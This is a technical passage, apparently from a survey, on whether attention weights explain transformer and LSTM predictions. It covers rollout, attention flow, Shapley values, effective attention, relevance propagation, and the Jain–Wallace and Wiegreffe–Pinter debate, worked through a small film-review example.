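On the verb task, rollout did much better than the last layer's raw weights. On sentiment, the kind of task in the film review, all three methods were nearly useless by this measure. In the first layer of the verb model, where rollout differs from raw weights only by adding the skip connection, its correlation with the token-replacement scores was only 0.32, compared with 0.69 for raw weights.

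Rollout treats a weight as the proportion of information transferred, so it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. It also assigns half of every state to the skip connection, far less than the share Kobayashi and colleagues measured. It produces the same map for every class, and it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

### Attention flow

Attention flow treats each weight as a capacity instead of a proportion, meaning the most that a connection can carry. For each input token, an algorithm finds the largest flow that can pass between the token and the readout. A single route can carry only as much as the connection with the smallest weight, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route.

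In the two-word example without the skip connection, 0.1 can flow from word 1 through position 1 and 0.8 through position 2, so the flow of word 1 is 0.9. The flow of word 2 is 0.2, the capacity of its connection to position 2. Giving the skip connection half the weight changes the flows to 0.5 and 0.6, which reverses the ranking of the two words, as it does with rollout. In both cases the flows add up to 1.1 because each is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every connection available.

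Flow also takes longer to compute. For a text of *n* tokens, the time for rollout grows with *n*² and the time for flow with *n*⁴, so doubling the length makes flow take sixteen times as long.

In models that predict text from left to right, early tokens can pass information to more positions than late ones, which inflates their scores. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, extended flow to such models and corrected for this. Even after this correction, the first token had the largest flow in GPT-2 and in a dialogue model, whatever the text. They suggested that this might be useful in the dialogue model because it was trained on short Reddit posts. Attention sinks are a more likely explanation because they also account for the result in GPT-2.

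### In what sense flows are Shapley values

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued that attention flows are Shapley values, which divide a payoff among players by averaging each player's effect on the payoff over all the orders in which the players could join. They also argued that attention weights are not Shapley values in any game unless every player receives equal attention.

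Their argument about weights starts from the fact that Shapley values add up to the total payoff. If each player's value is the attention it receives, the total payoff must be the total attention. Each position that distributes attention gives out exactly 1 in total, so it adds 1 to any group it joins and should have a Shapley value of 1. But some of these positions receive more attention than others, so their values can't all be 1. Input embeddings distribute no attention, and when one is absent, its weight passes to other players. It therefore adds 0 to any group and should have a Shapley value of 0, but some input embeddings do receive attention.

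For flows, they define the game differently. The players are the positions of one layer, such as the input tokens. One runs the maximum-flow algorithm once on the complete graph and records how much flow passes through each player. The payoff of a group *S* is the sum of its members' recorded flows:

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} |f_o(i)|$$

A player then adds its own recorded flow to every group, so this flow is its Shapley value.

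The result follows almost entirely from the choice of payoff. Any list of numbers is a list of Shapley values if a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. This includes the attention weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in "slick but hollow". The claim that attention weights can't be Shapley values therefore depends on assuming that an absent token's weight passes to the others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume this for weights but not for flows.

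Ethayarajh and Jurafsky justify the fixed flows by arguing that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through others in the same layer. Metzger and colleagues give a counterexample in which two tokens can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone could use all of this capacity, so the value of adding one depends on whether the other is present. The algorithm may also assign 0.5 to one token and 0 to the other, although they are interchangeable. This undermines Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's conclusion that a token with zero flow at some layer has no further information to contribute about the label.

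The two-word example has the same problem. Without the skip connection, the largest total flow from both words is 1, but the algorithm can divide it in infinitely many ways. The result depends on the game:

| Payoff of a group of words | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flows recorded in one run | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| New maximum flow for each group | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Sum of each word's separate maximum flow | 0.9 | 0.2 |

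Rollout's 0.82 and 0.18 are one of the possible maximum flows in the first row. If an algorithm happened to return them, they would be Shapley values under the theorem, even though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that rollout values can't be Shapley values.

Metzger and colleagues use the payoff in the last row and acknowledge that the connection to Shapley values is then trivial. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that maximum flows are often not unique in practice. They make the solution unique by adding a log barrier term to the optimisation, and they prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. They also allow capacities based on gradients, or on weights multiplied by gradients. One variant outperformed earlier methods in most of their classification tests.

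Whether the scores explain a prediction depends on the payoff. SHAP uses the model's output as the payoff, while Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game uses the flow through a fixed graph of attention weights. They acknowledge that this flow does not reflect whether the prediction is correct, but say that it reflects the model's confidence. In a classifier with a single readout position, however, the weights at every step add up to 1, so the total flow is always 1, whether the prediction is confident or uncertain.

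In an example from Metzger and colleagues, a sentiment model gave "John is a good killer" a 0.89 probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji at the end lowered this to 0.10 and made "positive" the most likely label, at 0.59. Among the ordinary tokens, "killer" still had the largest flow, even though the emoji had changed the prediction. Some heads directed all their flow to the emoji, but averaging over heads hid this.

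### Identifiability and effective attention

Brunner and colleagues showed that part of an attention weight often has no effect on the output, contrary to what rollout and flow assume. They call attention weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely. A head multiplies its weights by a matrix T, in which each row holds what one position can add to the output. At most *d_v* rows of T are linearly independent, where *d_v* is the number of entries in a value vector. In a longer text, some rows are combinations of others, so one can shift weight between positions without changing the output, and the weights are not identifiable.

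For *n* positions, there are at least *n* − *d_v* − 1 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the output, while keeping their sum at 1. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough shift keeps them positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 1,000 tokens would leave at least 935 ways. The film review has one, because it has three positions and one number as content. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.8 + 0 − 1.0 = −0.2, the same output as the original weights.

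Effective attention removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}\,A$$

LN(T) is the left null space of T, the set of all weight changes that leave the output unchanged. In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. The high average weight on separators in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which is consistent with evidence that these tokens have short value vectors.

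Effective attention still does not give each word's contribution. For "slick but hollow", its values are −0.04, 0 and +0.02. Multiplying these by the content scores of +4, 0 and −2 gives −0.16, 0 and −0.04, which add up to the correct output of −0.2. But this makes "slick" appear to lower the score, when it contributed +0.4. Brunner and colleagues compared effective attention with raw attention and showed that the two differ, but not that effective attention ranks words more accurately. The method also works on one head at a time, so it does not trace hidden states back to words.

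### Gradients and relevance propagation

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) multiplies across layers as rollout does, but it multiplies different quantities. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which assigns a relevance of 1 to the class being explained and passes it backwards through the network. Each operation divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total relevance stays the same.

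Dividing relevance in proportion to each contribution becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions partly cancel. The film review's output of −0.2 is the sum of contributions of +0.4, 0 and −0.6, so a relevance of 1 is divided into −2, 0 and +3. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance at skip connections.

Where attention weights multiply value vectors, the basic rule for propagating relevance assigns the full relevance to both, which doubles the total. Rescaling gives each half and restores the total, but nothing in the model's computation shows that the weights and the vectors deserve equal credit.

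They then multiply the relevance R of each attention weight by its gradient ∇A, set negative results to zero, and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\bigl(\nabla A_l \odot R_l\bigr)^{+}$$

Multiplying these matrices across layers gives the final map, which depends on the chosen class because the gradients do.

They tested the method on a transformer that classifies images. The two removal columns give the area under the model's accuracy curve as they hid more pixels. A good map should give a low number when the most relevant pixels are hidden first and a high number when the least relevant are hidden first. The last column shows how well the map matches the outline of the object.

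| Method | Most relevant removed first | Least relevant removed first | Match with object outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84% |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54% |
| Relevance × gradient, last layer | 18.01 | 52.43 | 78.32% |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70% |

Relevance and gradients accounted for much of the improvement over raw weights, even without any correction for mixing. When taken from the last layer alone, they beat rollout on two of the three measures. The outline test is weak evidence about faithfulness, because a model may recognise an object from its background. The film review test, which compared the highest-scoring words with passages that people had marked as reasons, is also weak evidence.

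Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified the method by replacing relevance with the attention weight itself. They start with R = I and update it at each self-attention layer:

$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_h\bigl(\nabla A \odot A\bigr)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Further rules cover models in which text attends to images or a decoder attends to an encoder. These rules reportedly give better results than existing methods adapted to the same models.

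Both versions discard negative values. In the film review, weight times gradient for the negative class is −0.4 for "slick", 0 for "but" and +0.6 for "hollow", so only "hollow" remains. The map shows the word behind the negative prediction but not that "slick" opposed it. In a one-layer model like this, the simplified version also omits the effect of "but" on the other words' weights.

Later work returned to full LRP, which can keep negative scores and follows the whole computation down to the input. Early versions for transformers did not pass relevance through the feed-forward parts, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes. A newer version from 2024, AttnLRP, adapts the rules to attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it in a form that needs only one backward pass:

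$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

Here *z* is the prediction, and ∇̃ is a gradient with modified rules at nonlinear, attention and normalisation steps. The scores are local, and the paper averages their absolute values over samples to get a global measure.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to make LRP independent of the model's architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, works on the graph of operations that software already records to compute gradients. An operation normally passes relevance on only after receiving it from everything that used its result. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) notes that earlier versions of LRP omit the relevance of a token's position in the text. A token's position can affect which positions attend to it, so a method that scores only the token's content may miss part of the reason for its weight.

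## The argument that attention disagrees with other importance scores

If attention weights show which words produced a prediction, they should pick out roughly the same words as other methods built for that purpose. Jain and Wallace tested this in 2019. Their argument has two premises:

1. A faithful explanation ranks the parts of an input in roughly the same order as established importance scores do.
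2. Attention weights rank them in a different order.

It follows that attention weights are not a faithful explanation. Most later critics accept the measurements behind this argument but deny that faithful explanations have to agree with one another. (Jain and Wallace also tested whether changing the weights changes the prediction, which is a separate argument.)

### The experiment

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven text classification tasks, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models on question answering and on SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, with one attention layer on top of its hidden states. This layer gives each word a single weight, so there are no heads or layers to choose between.

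They compared these weights with each word's leave-one-out score and gradient, using only the size of each effect and ignoring its direction. The disagreement they found therefore can't be due to attention weights never being negative.

To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

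A τ of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means no relationship. In "slick but hollow", attention ranks the words "but", "hollow", "slick", while leave-one-out ranks them "hollow", "slick", "but". Of the three word pairs, only "hollow" and "slick" are in the same order in both rankings, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

The table shows the average τ between attention weights and the other scores. Where there are two numbers, they are the lowest and highest averages across the predicted classes. The last column is for a simpler model, which Jain and Wallace call the average encoder. It processes each word separately before the attention layer, so no hidden state contains information from another word.

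| Task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Average encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
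| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Nearly all of these correlations were statistically significant on IMDB, but mainly because the reviews are long, averaging 179 words. With that many words, even a weak correlation is easy to distinguish from zero.

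### What the simpler encoder shows

The average encoder also has an attention layer, but its weights agree with gradients much better than the LSTM's do. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the LSTM's hidden states mix information from different words. This explanation fits the contrast well. It also narrows the conclusion, because the problem would then be treating a weight on a position as a weight on a word.

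However, the contrast is probably smaller than the table suggests, because of how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so that a small change to a word could alter the hidden states but not the weights. Their reason was that a heatmap shows one particular set of weights, and they wanted to know how much each word matters given those weights. It follows from their definitions that the gradient scores are

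$$g_t^{\text{average}} = c\,\alpha_t\left|\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right|, \qquad g_t^{\text{LSTM}} = c\,\left|\sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

where x_t is the input for word *t*, h_t is the hidden state at its position, θ is the output layer and *c* is the same for every word. In the average encoder, a word's gradient score is its attention weight times another factor. Some correlation between the two is therefore built in. In the LSTM, the gradient for one word depends on the weights of every position whose hidden state it influences.

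Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, because the model runs again without the word and computes new attention weights. With leave-one-out scores, the average encoder's correlations were still about 0.375 higher than the LSTM's. So the contrast is real, although the two encoders were trained separately and may have learned to rely on different words.

### Irrelevant words and rank correlation

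Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Suppose a text has 100 words, and two methods agree completely on the five most important ones but order the other 95 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs, 485 include at least one of the five words and have the same order in both rankings. The remaining pairs cancel out on average, so τ is only about 0.10. τ can also be high when the methods disagree about the most important words. If we move the top five words of one ranking to the bottom and otherwise keep the same order, the old and new rankings have no top-five words in common, yet τ between them is 0.81.

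Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words add noise and that agreement might be strong for the top few words alone. They reply that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, that correlation exceeded attention's correlation with leave-one-out by more than 0.2 and its correlation with gradients by about 0.25. SNLI was the only exception in the comparison with leave-one-out.

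This reply shows that the low correlations are probably not due to noise alone, but it assumes that noise affects all the comparisons equally. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a change in one word, and for small effects they measure almost the same thing, so they may rank even unimportant words similarly. Attention weights can differ widely between two words that both have no effect. Irrelevant words may therefore lower attention's correlations with the other two scores more than they lower the correlation between those two.

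The diabetes results may be an example. Jain and Wallace report that a few words strongly indicate the disease and that attention is more intuitive when the model predicts it. Yet attention's correlation with gradients was lower for patients predicted to have diabetes (0.38) than for the others (0.47). The discharge summaries average 1,858 words, so agreement on a few decisive words would hardly affect τ.

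Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, criticised other parts of the paper but called the correlation experiments "convincing". One of their results weakens the evidence from the most striking correlations in the table, those of 0.05 to 0.14 on 20 Newsgroups. When they forced the model to give every word the same weight, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Training does little to make attention weights informative when they barely improve the model's predictions. On diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did help there, but its correlations with the other scores were still below 0.5.

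### Do the other scores agree with one another?

In this argument, gradients and leave-one-out scores are the standard for judging attention. Jain and Wallace write that they don't consider these scores "ground truth", and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. They claim only that consistently poor agreement with several of these scores should make practitioners cautious. Other researchers still adopted agreement as a test of explanations. Abnar and Zuidema, for example, judged attention rollout by its correlation with other scores.

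Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested whether this standard makes sense by comparing the other methods with one another. They used LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input), and two fast approximations of SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. They applied all five to an LSTM like Jain and Wallace's and to the transformer DistilBERT, on two sentiment tasks and three that involve comparing two texts. For each dataset they trained three copies of each model and explained 500 test examples.

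They used raw attention weights for the LSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. The table averages their results over the five datasets.

| Pair of methods | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |
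| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |

On the LSTM, attention is the outlier, as Jain and Wallace found. The other methods had an average correlation of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. Both averages leave out pairs in which one method builds on the other. On DistilBERT, the other methods had an average correlation of 0.11 with one another and 0.17 with attention rollout, so judging methods by agreement would mean rating rollout above the others on this model.

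Agreement between methods depended heavily on the type of model. On short film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.87 for the LSTM but only 0.05 for DistilBERT. Agreement also varied by task. For the LSTM, the average among all methods, including attention, was 0.42 on the sentiment tasks and 0.23 on the tasks with two texts. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which compared methods on tabular data about defendants and loan applicants, also suggests that disagreement may increase with model complexity.

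The low correlation between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on DistilBERT is a particular problem for the standard, since both methods are supposed to approximate SHAP values. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two are not interchangeable, but the rankings differ so much that at least one probably approximates SHAP values poorly, except perhaps for the words that matter most.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, adds two objections to judging explanations by rank correlation. First, explanations may look alike even when their rankings are uncorrelated. In one film review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but their average τ was 0.01. Second, there may be no single correct ranking. If two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, it is unclear which word should rank first.

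They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. Checking against intuition doesn't solve the original problem, because it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Measurements since 2025

Recent studies of transformers also find substantial disagreement, including between methods that don't use attention weights. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens from five methods using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. SHAP and LIME had an average index of 0.31, or about 9 shared tokens out of 20. SHAP and a score that multiplies attention weights by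 their gradients had the lowest average of any pair, 0.19, or about 6 shared tokens.

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that agreement is lowest between attention-based methods and methods that treat the model as a black box. Their numbers support this only weakly. LIME agreed slightly better with the attention-based score (0.25) than with another black-box method, replacing single tokens (0.23). Averaged over all pairs, the agreement index was 0.26 when one of the methods used attention and 0.27 when neither did. The comparison also covers only five abstracts, and the index for SHAP and LIME ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 across them. The attention-based score also depends on gradients, so it isn't raw attention.

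*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) compares raw attention in BERT models with Shapley interaction values, which measure how much two tokens contribute jointly, beyond what each contributes separately. This is arguably fairer than a comparison with single-token scores, because each attention weight also belongs to a pair of positions. The correlations were still weak and inconsistent, but they became stronger when the researchers replaced the attention weights with the gradients of the output with respect to those weights. They describe this as a preliminary analysis of selected sentences.

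The same disagreement occurs outside language tasks. *Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026) presents a model that predicts pedestrian numbers from the buildings in rings around a location. The attention weights ranked the zone within 100 metres as most important, but according to SHAP that zone contributed little to the predictions. The paper does not establish the cause, but suggests that attention may reflect how much the model refers to each zone rather than how much the zone contributes to the result.

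SHAP and gradient methods can agree under some conditions, though. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 components that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, had extracted from a language model's hidden states. SHAP and two gradient methods had rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. These components are quite different from the words of a sentence, so the result doesn't contradict the low figures for DistilBERT.

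The attribution method used as the standard can also determine whether an attempt to improve explanations appears to work. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained language models to give explanations that match an attribution method's account of their answers. Training with either LIME or a version of Integrated Gradients mostly improved the match with the method used in training. Across 10,880 questions, the two methods ranked the same candidate explanation highest only about a fifth of the time.

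Some researchers still use agreement as evidence. *PLEX* (2025) proposes a faster way to explain text classifiers and reports that its top word matches LIME's nearly 80% of the time. The overlap is about 50% for the top three words, then rises as the lists get longer. The paper interprets this rise as growing consensus, but some increase is unavoidable because two lists that include every word of a sentence overlap completely.

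### What disagreement can show

*XALIGN* (2026) defends agreement more carefully, based on comparisons of LIME and two versions of SHAP on tabular data. It treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the explanation is correct. This is reasonable when the methods rest on different assumptions, but less convincing when they share one, such as how to replace removed features, because they may then share the resulting errors.

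Disagreement with another importance score doesn't prove that attention is unfaithful, because two correct scores can also disagree with each other. In "slick but hollow", Shapley values rank "slick" first and leave-one-out ranks "hollow" first, so the τ between their rankings is only 0.33. Both calculations were exact and used the same model, but they measure different effects of a word.

Finding out which score is wrong requires independent knowledge of which inputs the model needs. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, approximate this by training networks on simple logical rules, so that they can work out which inputs are enough to determine the answer. They also include irrelevant inputs, and expect a good method never to score these above the inputs the rule requires. In their earlier work with such a dataset, every method they analysed failed in some situations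 to capture all the necessary information. The standard is still approximate, because a network may reach the right answer in a way the rule doesn't suggest.

Disagreement can still refute a specific reading of the weights, such as the claim that removing a word with a large weight would change the prediction a lot. Leave-one-out tests that claim directly. The correlations of about 0.3 on IMDB show that the full ranking of attention weights is a poor guide to the effects of removing single words, but they don't show how well the ranking identifies the few words with the largest effects.

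## The argument that other attention weights give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace's second argument needs no other importance score as a standard. It concerns what the model would have predicted for the same text with different attention weights, and it has two premises:

1. If the attention weights are the reason for a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
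2. Very different weights often lead to the same prediction.

If both are true, the original weights can't be the reason for the prediction.

For instance, the model gives the words in "slick but hollow" weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and outputs −0.2. Weights of 0.3, 0 and 0.7 would give the same output, since 1.2 + 0 − 1.4 = −0.2, and a heatmap of them would leave "but" blank.

### Shuffling the weights and searching for others

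In their first test, Jain and Wallace kept each text's hidden states and randomly shuffled its attention weights across positions. They did this 100 times per text and took the median change in the predicted probabilities. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received a large weight. In the negative film review whose heatmap highlights "waste", the median change was 0.006.

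Their second test searched for the most different weights that leave the prediction almost unchanged. For text classification, the new prediction had to be within 0.01 of the original. For question answering, which has more possible answers, they allowed 0.05. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \tfrac12 \sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac12 \sum_t \tilde\alpha_t \ln\frac{\tilde\alpha_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \tilde\alpha_t}{2}$$

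The divergence is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for weights that have no position in common. In the film review, the alternative weights of 0.3, 0 and 0.7 have a divergence of 0.275 from the original weights, the largest possible for weights that give exactly −0.2.

The search often found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. For the review with "waste", it found weights that highlight "was" instead and still give a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. A large original weight on one word made alternative weights like these only slightly harder to find.

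The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the original ones. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is again because a few words strongly indicate the disease. For patients without the diagnosis, the search easily found very different weights.

Shuffling the weights and searching for alternatives support different conclusions. In the film review, the five other ways of arranging 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 give outputs from −0.8 to +2.2, and three of them change the prediction to favourable. Shuffling therefore shows that the weights matter a great deal here. A search would still find different weights with the same output, but that would prove only that at least one such alternative exists.

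### Why alternatives are easy to find

In these models, a linear output layer follows the attention layer. The score that the model converts into a probability is therefore a weighted average of content scores, as in the film review:

$$\text{score} = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t, \qquad c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here h_t is the hidden state at position *t* and θ is the output layer (a constant term would make no difference). Brunner and colleagues' method of counting the independent ways to shift weights without changing a head's output also applies here. With one content score per position, a text of *T* positions has *T* − 2 such ways, or 177 for an average IMDB review of 179 words. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point less formally and find it unsurprising that the search succeeds with so much freedom.

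The tolerance of 0.01 also gives the score more room to vary when the model is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, but any score below −3.9 passes the test because it gives a probability under 0.02.

Shuffling has no such freedom, so its small effects need another explanation. Confidence probably explains some of them. Another likely cause is that an LSTM's hidden states may all contain information from the whole text. If they all support the same prediction, their content scores are similar and almost any weighted average gives that prediction. In that case the attention weights make little difference, and a heatmap of them is misleading.

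### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that attention weights are "not a primitive", meaning that the model computes them with parameters it learned together with all its other parts. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from this computation and searched for new ones separately for each text, so they didn't show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights.

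The other objection is that a prediction can have more than one explanation. On this view, attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recount Jain's answers to both objections in their joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* Jain agreed that researchers should study the attention model rather than a single heatmap, but asked why they then show heatmaps of a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction may have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used.

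### Four tests of attention in a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using the same kind of LSTM. The simplest is the comparison between learned and equal weights described earlier. They argue that a task can't show whether learned weights explain anything if the model predicts equally well without them.

Another test trains an entire second model to imitate the first model's predictions with different attention weights. For each text, training minimises

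$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

where *b* is the original model and *a* is its imitator, which Wiegreffe and Pinter call the adversary. TVD is the difference between their predicted probabilities, KL is a measure of how far the adversary's weights are from the original ones, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. Unlike the separate searches, this produces a single set of parameters that has to work for every text.

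The table gives F1 scores from both tests. The adversary's scores come from the best model whose weights had an average divergence of at least 0.4 from the original weights.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights | Adversary | Adversary's divergence (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
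| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |

Equal attention weights barely changed accuracy on AG News, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped it from the later tests, along with 20 Newsgroups. They kept SST as a borderline case. It is fair to criticize the news tasks as evidence about attention in general, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to explain a news classifier with a heatmap, because the weights contribute little to that classifier's accuracy.

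The adversaries predicted about as well as the original models. This answers much of the objection that the alternative weights were artificial, because a trained model now computes them for every text. On IMDb, the results at higher values of λ are even stronger evidence against attention weights as explanations. An adversary whose weights hardly overlapped with the original ones (a divergence of 0.691) still had an F1 score of 0.888. On diabetes, however, the F1 score fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, below the score with equal weights.

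However, an adversary is a different model from the one whose prediction needs explaining. Its hidden states may contain different information, and its attention weights may correctly describe its own computation. The adversary shows that trained models can reach the same predictions in different ways, but it does not show which words mattered in the original model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds to measure how much the attention weights vary when nobody tries to change them. On SST, the weights varied little. On the diabetes data, they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, so the very different weights that the search had found for such patients are less remarkable. The comparison is a useful baseline, but it doesn't make those weights better explanations.

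For the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler model that, like the average encoder, processes each word separately. They fixed the weights with which it combines the words, and compared several sources for these weights:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
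| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On SST and IMDb, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. On the anemia dataset, it did as well with the adversary's weights as with the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the high share of positive examples and to a few indicative words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. They conclude that attention learns something meaningful in ordinary training about how words relate to predictions.

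That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns how useful the weights are to another model. The IMDb adversary whose weights led to the score of 0.700 had an F1 score of 0.905 on its own predictions. An LSTM can therefore predict well with weights that are a poor guide to the words, presumably because its hidden states carry information from elsewhere in the review. The test suggests that ordinary training doesn't usually produce such weights, but it doesn't suggest that the original weights show how the LSTM reached a particular prediction.

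The test also doesn't rule out that the weights leak part of the answer to the simple model. The LSTM processes the whole review before it computes the weights, so it could give more weight to words that agree with its prediction. The predictors in L2X received part of the answer in a similar way, through the choice of features.

### What each side conceded

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist for LSTMs on some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation". On most of their datasets, the adversary's weights could change a lot before its predictions changed much. They accepted that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but found that the separate searches had greatly exaggerated the effect.

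They also accepted that the demand for a unique explanation is well defined if an explanation has to be faithful. Their defence relies partly on a weaker definition, under which an explanation only has to be plausible. Several plausible explanations can coexist, and researchers need human judges to evaluate them. But Jain and Wallace had asked about faithfulness, so this defence supports a different claim from the one they disputed.

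Jain and Wallace conceded that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they had found. They also acknowledged that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but they would want the model to highlight all of them. They noted that some people may be satisfied with an explanation that is sufficient but not complete.

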